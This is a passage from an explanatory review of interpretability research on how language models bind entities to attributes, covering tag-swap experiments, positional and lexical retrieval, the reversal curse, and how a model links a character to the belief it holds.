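In the text, Anna still loves the pie. But Anna and the jam now both have tag 0, so the predicted answer to "What does Anna love?" is "the jam". Swapping the tags on Anna and Ben instead should have the same effect. Swapping both pairs of tags should make the answer "the pie" again, because Anna and the pie then share tag 1.

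The table shows these predictions with the accuracies Feng and Steinhardt measured in their stories about capitals. They always counted the original answer as correct, so a successful swap gives an accuracy near zero.

| Tags swapped | Anna | Ben | Pie | Jam | Predicted answer for Anna | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the pie | 0.99 | 1.00 |
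| attributes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the jam | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| entities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the jam | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the pie | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The scores were low because the model almost always gave the other person's answer. If the intervention had merely damaged the model's representations, we would expect the model to guess between the two answers and score about 0.5. A second intervention undid the first, and adding random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

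The model can also reason from the altered pairing. In a harder version of the task, the question listed the favourite colours of people in various cities and asked which colour Elizabeth liked, so the model had to combine her city with the list. LLaMA-65b, a larger model, got this right about three-quarters of the time. When either set of tags was swapped, it gave the original answer about a quarter of the time.

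### Do models always use tags?

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. The tags don't seem to be specific to one kind of story. In stories about capitals with three people, they replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Guessing would score 0.33. The model scored 0.88 with tags from the capitals task itself, 0.80 with tags from stories about favourite foods, and 0.71 with tags from descriptions of coloured shapes, but only 0.47 with tags from a task with sentence-long biographies.

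One of these tasks lists all the people before any of the countries, as in "Anna and Ben live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." Tags from that task scored 0.87, so the tag probably doesn't just mark which words share a sentence.

The set of tags doesn't seem to be fixed. Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by mixing tag vectors in different proportions, and LLaMA-13b used them successfully if they were far enough apart. When two tags were close together, the model did little better than chance.

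They also found a task in which a model uses the other solution. They gave tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. The model wrote the label directly into the vectors at the end of the option. Copying those vectors from a list with the labels swapped changed almost all the answers, although the words at those positions were identical. If the model had been using tags, the copy should have had no effect, because the option and its tag were the same in both lists. So transformers can use tags, but their design doesn't require it.

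### The order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt's method of extracting tags doesn't make clear what the tags represent. In a story with one food per person, the jam goes with the second person and is also the second food mentioned. A difference between second attributes and first ones could therefore reflect either which person the food goes with or the order in which the foods are mentioned.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that models match attributes to entities using the order in which the text mentions the entities. They gave models texts that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, then asked what one of the boxes contained. They took the model's vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle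 layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text mentioned them. Dai et al. call the information along this direction the ordering ID.

They then moved the vector for the first box along the direction in steps of equal size. In one text, Box Z contained the coffee, and the objects were, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, string, a watch and meat. Over six steps, the model's answers for what Box Z contained were the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat, so it skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a stretch of the direction, and a step of fixed size can stay within one stretch or jump over the next. Over many texts, the model's score for each object peaked after roughly the number of steps predicted by the object's place in the order.

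To separate a box's order from its token position, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the text, which moves every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This fits with position independence. The model may use the layout of the text to assign the tags, but once it has them, it doesn't need the words' exact positions.

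More surprisingly, objects and boxes still line up along this direction when there is nothing to bind. In the original texts, an object's value along the direction correlated strongly with its box's value. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were merely lying around, with no object in any box, the correlation was only slightly weaker. So the model can't be representing the fact that the coffee is *in* Box Z by giving the two the same place in the order. That place is more like a row number, which the model can use to look up the answer if something else indicates that the row contains one. Dai and colleagues didn't show how the model assigns these numbers, because they examined only the vectors in the question, not those in the story.

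The next step is to find where the model compares the numbers. Feng and Steinhardt had guessed that some attention heads do it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found such heads in Llama 3.1-8B using texts with nine objects and nine boxes. An attention score is the query multiplied by a key, so we can split the query $q$ into parts and see how much each contributes:

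$$q \cdot k = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k + q_{\text{identity}} \cdot k + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k.$$

In this formula, $k$ is the key at one of the boxes, not the number of a tag. To isolate the part that depends on order, Lee and colleagues compared how queries relate to keys when the box and the object in the question have the same place in the order and when they have different places. The difference took up only two or three dimensions. When they swapped the coordinates of the right box and a wrong one in these dimensions, some of the attention moved to the wrong box, even when the question was about an object they hadn't used to find the dimensions.

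But the object's identity also contributed, through a separate set of nine or ten dimensions, and moving most of the attention required exchanging both sets. This agrees with *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which found that models combine retrieval by position with other mechanisms.

### When one person has several attributes

One tag per person isn't enough for most real texts. Suppose Anna loves the pie and hates the soup, while Ben loves the jam and hates the toast. If Ben has only one tag, it links him to both the jam and the toast without distinguishing which he loves and which he hates. Feng and Steinhardt tested facts with three parts, such as that Carol from Italy likes the arts, but they kept one part the same in both sentences, so one tag per sentence was still enough.

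Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use a grid instead of a list. Each cell of the grid stands for one entity combined with one relation, and the model stores an attribute with the coordinates of its cell:

| | Relation 1: loves | Relation 2: hates |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Anna | the pie | the soup |
| Entity 2: Ben | the jam | the toast |

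To find the grid, they generated texts in which several people or things each had several attributes, and recorded the layer 15 vector at every attribute in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They labelled each vector with its two numbers, so the toast would be (2, 2). They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions in the vectors that best predicted the labels. Two to five directions gave a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the vectors along the top two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other.

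The regression used the labels, so the fit alone doesn't show that the model uses the grid. Dai and colleagues therefore moved attributes around it. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question gives "Sean to Perm" as an example and asks for the matching city for Jose without naming the relation, so the model has to infer it from Perm. As they moved the vector at "Berlin" across the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest inside Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Accuracy dropped sharply when they disturbed the vectors along the grid's directions, but changed little when they used random directions.

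On their account, the model takes the relation number from Perm and the entity number from Jose, and together they identify the cell that contains Berlin. If so, researchers should be able to change either number by itself. When they shifted the relation number at the example city, the score for the original answer fell and the score for the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. Shifting the entity number at the name had the corresponding effect. The model seems to assemble the cell's address from separate parts, which the earlier experiments with one tag per pair couldn't show.

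A relation apparently keeps the number it got when the text first introduced it, and that number isn't simply a count of the attributes mentioned so far. Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third people, so that a person's current city might come before his birthplace. The directions they found in the shuffled texts still predicted the relation numbers in the original texts well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

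Other results suggest that the grid is partly tied to the content of the text. If a text says that Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, the two jobs he has are close together in the grid's directions, and so are the two he dislikes. The relation coordinate therefore depends partly on what the relation means. The grid's position also varies with the subject of the text. Directions learned from texts about one subject often predicted the numbers poorly in texts about another, until the researchers added a fixed shift to align them.

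These results come from two models of about 8 billion parameters reading texts written by a program or another model. Dai and colleagues don't explain how the models assign the numbers, and they leave open the possibility that other mechanisms contribute to the answers. Still, two coordinates would be useful for attributing mental states, since a story can include both what Ben thinks about the cup and what he wants it to be.

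### Any entity with any attribute

A model can also use tags to find a pairing that the text never states. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, gave four Gemma and Llama models texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and someone then swaps the contents. The models seem to keep the original tags and account for the swap only when asked a question, rather than rewriting the stored pairs. If the question is about Box R, they use Box S's tag, 1, in place of Box R's tag, 0, and retrieve the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

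In one of the Gemma models, Oh and Demberg identified a group of attention heads that select the place to fetch from, regardless of which object is there. When they copied these heads' attention pattern from a text that called for the object in the other place, the model's score for that object rose by 6.79. When they copied it from a text that had different objects but called for the same place, the score for the new object rose by only 0.26.

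In the additive version, $b_A(1)$ is the same vector whether the model adds it to the jam or the pie, and $b_E(1)$ is the same for Ben as for anyone else. A model that can form $f_E(\text{Ben}) + b_E(1)$ and $f_A(\text{pie}) + b_A(1)$ therefore has what it needs to pair Ben with the pie, even if Ben has only appeared with the jam before. This matters for systematicity because such tags can, in principle, join any entity to any attribute without a separate entry for each pairing, which a lookup table would need.

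Whether a network learns such tags depends on its training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to answer questions about two entity–attribute pairs made of arbitrary tokens. They estimated the tag vectors using half of the entities and swapped the tags on the other half. With varied training data, the swap made the network answer with the other entity's attribute every time. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it did so 23% of the time. It worked 44% of the time when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, and the two groups switched roles after training. With varied data, the swap also worked every time in a network without attention, so the tags don't seem to come from the transformer's design.

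The hypothesized mechanism can join any attribute to any entity, but a real model may only approximate it. The accuracies from the swap experiments don't show that binding works for every pair. Feng and Steinhardt averaged theirs over 100 randomly chosen stories, which could easily hide a failure on one particular person and country.

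## When does binding break down, and does it extend to new pairs?

Most of the evidence for binding IDs and ordering IDs comes from short texts, with two or three people or at most nine boxes. Novels have many more characters, and finding someone by their place in a list gets harder as the list grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. All nine were tested on two of the ten tasks, and two of them were tested on all ten.

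### Three ways to find Tim's tea

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" It could find the answer by *positional* retrieval, which looks up the fourth pair because Tim is in it; by *lexical* retrieval, which looks for the word paired with the name "Tim"; or by *reflexive* retrieval, which follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself.

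The last of these is needed for questions like "Who loves tea?", even though a model with a pointer to "tea" may seem to have practically answered already. The model can attend only to earlier text, so its vector at "Tim", which comes before "tea", can't contain anything about tea. The model therefore can't find Tim by searching for a vector that contains information about tea. It first has to get a pointer to Tim from somewhere later in the text, and then follow it.

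All three methods give the same answer on an ordinary text. To tell them apart, the researchers used a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They took the vector at the end of this question, from a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the model's run on the first text. The model's new answer depends on what the vector encodes.

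| What the copied vector carries | Method | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| the second pair | positional | jam |
| the name "Ann" | lexical | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | reflexive | pie |
| nothing relevant | none | tea |

The answer "pie" doesn't show whether the vector contains a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. So the researchers changed "pie" to "cod" in the second text, a word that doesn't appear in the first. The copied vector no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as we would expect if it contained a pointer with nothing to point to in the first text. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

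With 20 groups in the text, position almost completely controlled the answer for the first and last groups, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. When none of the three methods predicted the answer, the model usually answered from a group near the one that position picked out, for example the eleventh instead of the tenth. Lexical and reflexive retrieval made up for some of this imprecision. The model relied mostly on lexical retrieval when the question asked for the last item in a group, and on reflexive retrieval when it asked for the first.

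*Mixing Mechanisms* combines the three in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups picked out by position, name and pointer, and the $w$'s are weights estimated from the model's behaviour. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single item. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring items. The curve's width, $\sigma$, varies along the list.

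If the curve's width $\sigma$ is 0.5, its height is 0.80 at the correct group and 0.11 at the next one. If $\sigma$ is 3, the heights are 0.133 and 0.126, so position barely distinguishes the two groups, and the model needs the name or the pointer to choose between them.

The researchers fitted the formula to one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared its predictions with the model's actual probabilities after interventions. The formula scored about 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical. A version in which position picks out exactly one group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all the groups as equally likely. But that version understates how much position contributes. When position instead gives a bell curve over the groups, it scores between 0.69 and 0.84 by itself, depending on which item the question asks for. So more than half of the improvement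 comes from the bell curve, and the rest from the other two methods.

With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, lexical retrieval also contributed less and positional information became less precise, especially in the first half of the text. The paper suggests that this might help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

Positional retrieval should work equally well for any name, as long as the model can locate it. Lexical retrieval uses the name itself, so it might be what fails if a model has trouble with a particular name, such as Ben. *Mixing Mechanisms* averages over many randomly filled texts, so its results don't show whether any name causes such trouble.

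### Two facts on one word

Models can fail at binding even when a text describes only two people. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They then asked what Alice or Bob prepares or consumes. People find this easy, but when a model reaches the word "food", it has to connect that word with both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming.

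Most models were nearly perfect when Bogdan and Lindsey split the text into four sentences, beginning with "Alice prepares food." Models also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". All three versions contain the same combinations of people, actions and objects. So the models could form each combination, but had trouble when they had to store two of them at the same word.

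Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing between the two objects. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that even 75% isn't a success. A model that stored only one fact at each object could answer two of the four questions and would, on average, guess one of the other two correctly.

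They don't know how the frontier models keep the two facts apart. The models may store a combined vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", both at "food". Each word may instead have two compartments, with Alice and preparing in one and Bob and consuming in the other. Or a model might move one of the facts to the next token, such as the full stop. The first possibility would be the least reassuring for systematicity. If "Alice prepares" is a single unanalysed unit, it has the same problem as the feature "John as agent" that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

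The models had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning will often avoid the problem by first rewriting the sentence as several simpler ones. But ordinary sentences can also have two people sharing one object, as in "Anna believes and Ben doubts that the key is lost", and a model that understands each attitude separately might still mix up who believes and who doubts.

Bogdan and Lindsey also examined Qwen3-32B's internal vectors as it read descriptions of eight characters. While the model was reading about one character, its vectors still contained the previous character's trait, encoded along largely separate directions. In shorter lists, they found that the model used this extra copy to work out who came after Alice and whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, but not to say whether anyone was tall or to name the tall character. Changing Alice's trait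 in the vectors at the words about her changed the answers to those last two questions, while changing the copy at the words about Bob, who came next, had almost no effect.

### Wrong answers with the right pairing inside

When a model gives the wrong answer, it may have failed to store the pairing, or it may have stored it and failed to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

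Each of their texts listed eight things, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the eight. They drew new pairs at random for every trial, so a model couldn't do well by remembering which things usually go with which tasks. They trained a linear probe to read the right task from the model's vector at the end of the question, then examined the trials that the model itself got wrong.

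Fourteen models made enough mistakes to analyse. On those mistakes, the probe found the right pairing about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random from the eight listed tasks. The difference was 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30.

The probe's output might have depended on the last task in the list, or on something else unrelated to the pairing. To check, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each of its eight items in turn. A probe unaffected by the question would give the same answer every time and be right one time in eight. The actual probe was right about half the time.

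They also tested whether the information could change the model's answer. Whenever the probe and the model gave different answers, they shifted the model's vector away from its own answer and toward the probe's, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Random shifts of the same size corrected fewer mistakes. The probe-guided shifts also made some right answers wrong. Depending on the model, between 64% and 97% of the originally right answers stayed right.

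Among the models that made enough mistakes to measure, the more accurate ones generally had the right pairing available in a larger share of their mistakes. If that trend continues, a good model's occasional error is especially weak evidence that the model never formed the pairing. But the two most accurate models made too few mistakes to measure, and both are small by current standards.

### Why shared parts interfere

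A model that uses the same representation of Ben in every story can combine him with anything, but this reuse also makes it easier to confuse one combination with another. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with models that take images as well as text.

They ask a model to find a green T among green L's and red T's. The model might use a *compositional* code, which represents a green T by combining a vector for green with a vector for T, and reuses these vectors for other green things and other T's. Or it might use a *conjunctive* code, which has a separate, unrelated vector for each pair of colour and shape. The table shows how well each object might match a search for a green T under each code, if each shared feature adds one point to the compositional score and a perfect match gets two points under either code.

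| Object | Compositional code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| green T | 2 | 2 |
| green L | 1 | 0 |
| red T | 1 | 0 |
| red L | 0 | 0 |

With one green T and ten objects that each share one of its features, the attention formula gives the green T a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + 10e)$, or about 0.21, under the compositional code and $e^2/(e^2 + 10)$, or about 0.42, under the conjunctive code. A trained model could sharpen these scores, but the distractors would still be harder to suppress under the compositional code.

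Haputhanthri and colleagues found signs of a compositional code in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the model one object at a time and measured how similar its vectors were for different objects. These similarities correlated at 0.93 with those expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with those expected from a conjunctive code. When the model searched a scene with several objects, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, as the interference account predicts.

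Conjunctive codes would avoid this interference, but the model would again be relying on a lookup table. If it had learned separate codes for the green T and the red L, it would have no code for the green L. Researchers who study human cognition have proposed that people face the same trade-off and get around it by attending to objects one at a time. Training the models to do something similar, writing down each object's coordinates in turn, eliminated their binding errors and helped them generalize beyond their training. Rewriting "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences presumably helps for a similar reason.

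This suggests a way to find out why a model fails to attribute the belief about the blue cup to Ben. If the cause is interference, the model should do better when we remove the other characters or give them less similar beliefs. If the model has no way to combine Ben with that belief, it should fail no matter how we change the rest of the story.

### New pairings and new parts

Interference can break a familiar pairing as easily as a new one. Small networks are the easiest place to test whether novelty itself causes failures, because researchers control their training data.

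When Li and Webb swapped tags in their small networks, they tested entities they hadn't used to estimate the tag vectors. But those entities could have appeared in the networks' training data.

However, the pairings were almost certainly new to the network. A vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens allows roughly 400 million entity-attribute pairs, and five million training sequences with two pairs each can cover at most 10 million of them, or 2.5%. The swap still worked every time, so the network could evidently retrieve attributes from pairings that were not in its training data. The tokens themselves were very familiar, since each would have appeared as an entity about 500 times on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about new tokens.

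A second task shows that a network can give right answers without a reusable representation of the rule. The network saw three tokens that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "cat dog cat", or an ABB pattern, such as "cat dog dog", and had to complete a new sequence by the same rule. Li and Webb replaced the network's representation of one rule with its representation of the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. With 100 tokens and two rules, the swap worked only 5% of the time when the network first reached 95% accuracy. With ten rules, it worked 95% of the time. The networks with only two rules did eventually develop a reusable representation, but long after they had started giving right answers.

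Before then, these networks apparently relied on statistics about particular tokens. Li and Webb tested for such shortcuts by training networks on sequences in which each token appeared only as A or only as B, then testing them with the roles reversed. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed this test, despite being nearly perfect on sequences like those in training, but networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed.

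In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) observed a transformer develop a binding mechanism on top of a shortcut. They trained the model, which has 38 million parameters, on programs of 16 assignments each. A program might include `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j` among irrelevant lines, and the model has to find the value of `w` by following the chain from `w` to `j` to `k` to 2. The chains had up to four steps.

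At first the network learned only that the answer was a number, and it scored about 12%. It then jumped to 56% by mostly giving the number in the first or second line, which often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99%. In the final network, Wu and colleagues found separate sets of directions for numbers and for variable names. Swapping the contents of these sets changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

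They also trained a version of the network without 10% of the combinations of variable and number (about 26 of the 260 pairings of a letter with a digit), and put those combinations in the test. Each letter and digit still appeared in training in other combinations, which makes this close to the ideal test for Ben and the blue cup. The network learned at about the same pace as the original and reached about the same accuracy.

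That is good evidence that the network had no general problem with new combinations, though the average could still fail to reveal failures on particular combinations. If each combination decides the answer in roughly one program out of 260, a network that always failed on `k = 2` would lose only about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

The network still used its shortcut of taking the number straight from the first line when the answer was there, and followed the chain only when the answer was elsewhere. On programs with as few as 2 or as many as 25 lines, it did well if the answer came after the first line, but its accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply when the program had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. It could also follow chains of up to 13 steps as long as the answer wasn't in the opening lines. So the network had learned a fairly general way to bind numbers to variables,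 but failed on some easy programs because it used the shortcut instead. These failures depended on where the answer was rather than on which variable went with which number.

### Facts stored in the weights

In all these experiments, the pairing is in the prompt. Models are much less flexible with pairings learned in training. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported the best-known example, the *reversal curse*. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) illustrates it with a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" but can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is".

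The reversal curse is different from a failure of systematicity, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse by whether a model that learns that $A$ stands in relation $R$ to $B$ can get from $B$ back to $A$ using the *inverse* of $R$, as "husband of" is the inverse of "wife of". "Mr. Smith is the husband of Mrs. Smith" and "Mrs. Smith is the wife of Mr. Smith" report the same fact. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" report different facts, and the second doesn't follow from the first. A model with the reversal curse could therefore still represent both thoughts about John and the girl. But the curse does make the model's stored knowledge look somewhat like a phrase book, in which each sentence is learned separately.

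Models have much less trouble when the same sentence is in the prompt. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) write in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models can generalize flexibly from information in the context but often fail to do so from information in their weights. Reflexive retrieval is one way for a model to answer a reversed question such as "Who loves tea?" when the text is in the prompt.

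Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether different training could remove the reversal curse. They taught models most facts in both directions, so that a model could learn that the relations were reversible, and held back the reverse of the others for testing. Models trained to predict the next token, as is standard, scored near 0%. They then tried two methods that hide some of the words and train the model to recover them. One used models that read in both directions, and the other gave a left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the full sentence.

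| Test | Reads in both directions | Left to right, with a gapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary tokens | 100% | 99.5% |
| nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Accuracy fell to 0% on all three tests when the training never hid $A$ and so never required the model to recover it from $B$. The improvement seems to come from practice in the missing direction. The models' representation of a fact was no closer to that of its reverse than we would expect if the two were separate entries, and a linear probe could not find a distinctive step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored each fact twice, though they acknowledge that they could have missed a more complicated, nonlinear connection.

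Other recent work is more optimistic about ordinary left-to-right models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on specially designed data. It succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. They also prove that a single-layer transformer can overcome the curse with the right data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that the curse is caused by the order of words in training, rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, and that training on both orders largely removes the problem. So the curse isn't an absolute limit on transformers, but a model that has to be trained on both orders of each fact hasn't learned to reverse facts in general.

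Wang and Sun think the deeper problem is binding. They first trained standard transformers on facts that represented each person with a single vector instead of a name. These networks learned to reverse facts that had appeared in training in only one direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. When the names were made of several tokens, as real names usually are, the reversal curse returned.

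They suggest two reasons. The first is that a model represents Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads about him, and in its upper layers when it is about to produce his name, and it may never learn that the two representations concern the same man. The second is interference during learning. If $a$ and $b$ are the model's vectors for two people, one step of training changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

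where $L$ is the model's error, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the patterns of activity that the two names produce. The first term is the change that would help with the first person. The second is a change meant for the other person, and it disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap ($\alpha \cdot \beta = 0$). Learning something about Tom Smith may therefore alter what the model has stored about Tom Jones. Wang and Sun built a modified network that did learn to reverse facts about named people, and it got worse as more people shared a first or last name.

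These experiments used small models, with at most 4 billion parameters in the two studies by Coda-Forno and Ma and their colleagues, so we can't tell from them how badly the curse affects the largest models. But they suggest that it matters whether a belief attribution comes from the training data or the prompt. Suppose a model learns from a single sentence in its training data that a minor character in an obscure novel thinks the well is poisoned. It might be able to say what she thinks when given her name, but not be able to name her when asked who thinks the well is poisoned. If the sentence were in the prompt, it would probably answer both questions correctly.

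## How does a language model bind a belief to the character who holds it?

To represent that Ben loves jam, a model has to link a person to a food. Beliefs are more complicated. If Bob fills a bottle with beer, the model has to link Bob, the bottle and the beer to represent his belief that the bottle contains beer. It also has to keep his belief separate from other people's beliefs and from the facts, because Carla may not know what is in the bottle, and Bob will be wrong if someone has secretly replaced the beer with water.

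### Reading beliefs with probes

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained probes that could decode from models' internal representations both what a protagonist believes and what is true in the story. According to Prakash and colleagues, intervening on them also substantially changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, so the models' answers depended on these representations. Steele and colleagues report that a later study by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that models represent the facts in their earliest layers and the protagonist's belief only in intermediate layers.

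Comparing one protagonist's belief with the facts doesn't show that a model represents *whose* belief it is. A model could do well by representing the mistaken view in the story without representing who holds it.

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, tried to decode the mental states of two speakers bargaining over food, water and firewood in more realistic dialogues. They took a model's vectors from one layer at a time, inserted them into a second copy of the model, and asked the copy what each speaker believed. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the best score for either speaker's beliefs was about 28%. Scores were highest for the first few layers and fell below 10% by layer 24. On a second set of dialogues, in which one speaker tries to persuade the other, the best score was about 81%.

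Li and colleagues conclude that models encode this information mainly in their early layers. But a vector from an early layer is still close to the word it came from, so the second copy may have inferred the beliefs itself from the dialogue.

### Bob, Carla and the beer

Prakash and colleagues tried to trace the whole computation from the characters' names to the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that Meta released in 2024. In their running example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes is in one of the containers, and the prompt instructs it to answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about the container.

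On their account, the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer each come first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each come second. The model then copies the tags for the character and the container to the position of the drink, where it also keeps the drink's own tag:

| Position | Tags to match | Tag to fetch |
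|---|---|---|
| "beer" | character 1, container 1 | drink 1 |
| "coffee" | character 2, container 2 | drink 2 |

If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model gathers the tags for Carla and the cup at the last token of the prompt. In the *binding lookback*, attention matches them with the tags at "coffee" and fetches the tag "drink 2". This tag identifies the drink but doesn't contain the word itself. In the *answer lookback*, attention then uses the tag to find the position of the second drink and fetches "coffee".

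In each lookback, one copy of a tag stays with the stored information, and another goes to the place where the model will need that information. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can't prepare for every possible question, but it can label the information so that it can be retrieved at later tokens.

The most informative experiment is an interchange intervention by Prakash and colleagues. In the first story, the correct answer for Carla and the cup is "coffee". In the second, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea". When they copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first, the model gave an answer that it had given in neither original run.

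If the vector contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only information about Carla and the cup, the model should still answer "coffee". If it contained the tag "drink 1", the model should answer "beer", even though the question isn't about Bob and Carla knows nothing about his beer. Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, which makes sense if the model had fetched the word by then.

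They located the other steps with similar swaps:

| Layers | Position | What the model has there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers in the story | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | drinks in the story | copies of those IDs, and the drink's own |
| 34–52 | last token of the prompt | the ordering ID of the right drink |
| 52–56 | last token of the prompt | the model fetches the drink itself |

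To find the tags at the drinks, for example, the researchers used a second version of the story with its two sentences swapped, so that "beer" was the second drink instead of the first. They replaced the vector at each drink in the original with the vector for the same word in the reordered story, and the model answered "beer" instead of "coffee". The words were the same, so the change in the answer must have come from what the model had added to their vectors.

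Recombination depends on whether the model can change one tag and keep the other. Suppose someone asks what Carla believes the *bottle* contains. Neither drink has both Carla's tag and the bottle's tag, so the answer is "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues changed only the queried character's tag to the other character's, the model named a drink instead. Changing only the container's tag had the same effect. So the model treats the character and the container separately, rather than having one unanalysed feature for each combination.

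### Who could see what

If the story adds that Bob can watch Carla, Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third step, the *visibility lookback*. The model creates a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there and passes another to the tokens that follow. It can then match the two copies to fetch information about the character Bob was watching.

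One test used pairs of stories that differed only in whether the character in the question could see the other character. Copying the vectors at the visibility sentence from one story to the other changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This is what we would expect if the model has to match a tag in one place with a tag in the other, since replacing only one tag would leave them mismatched.

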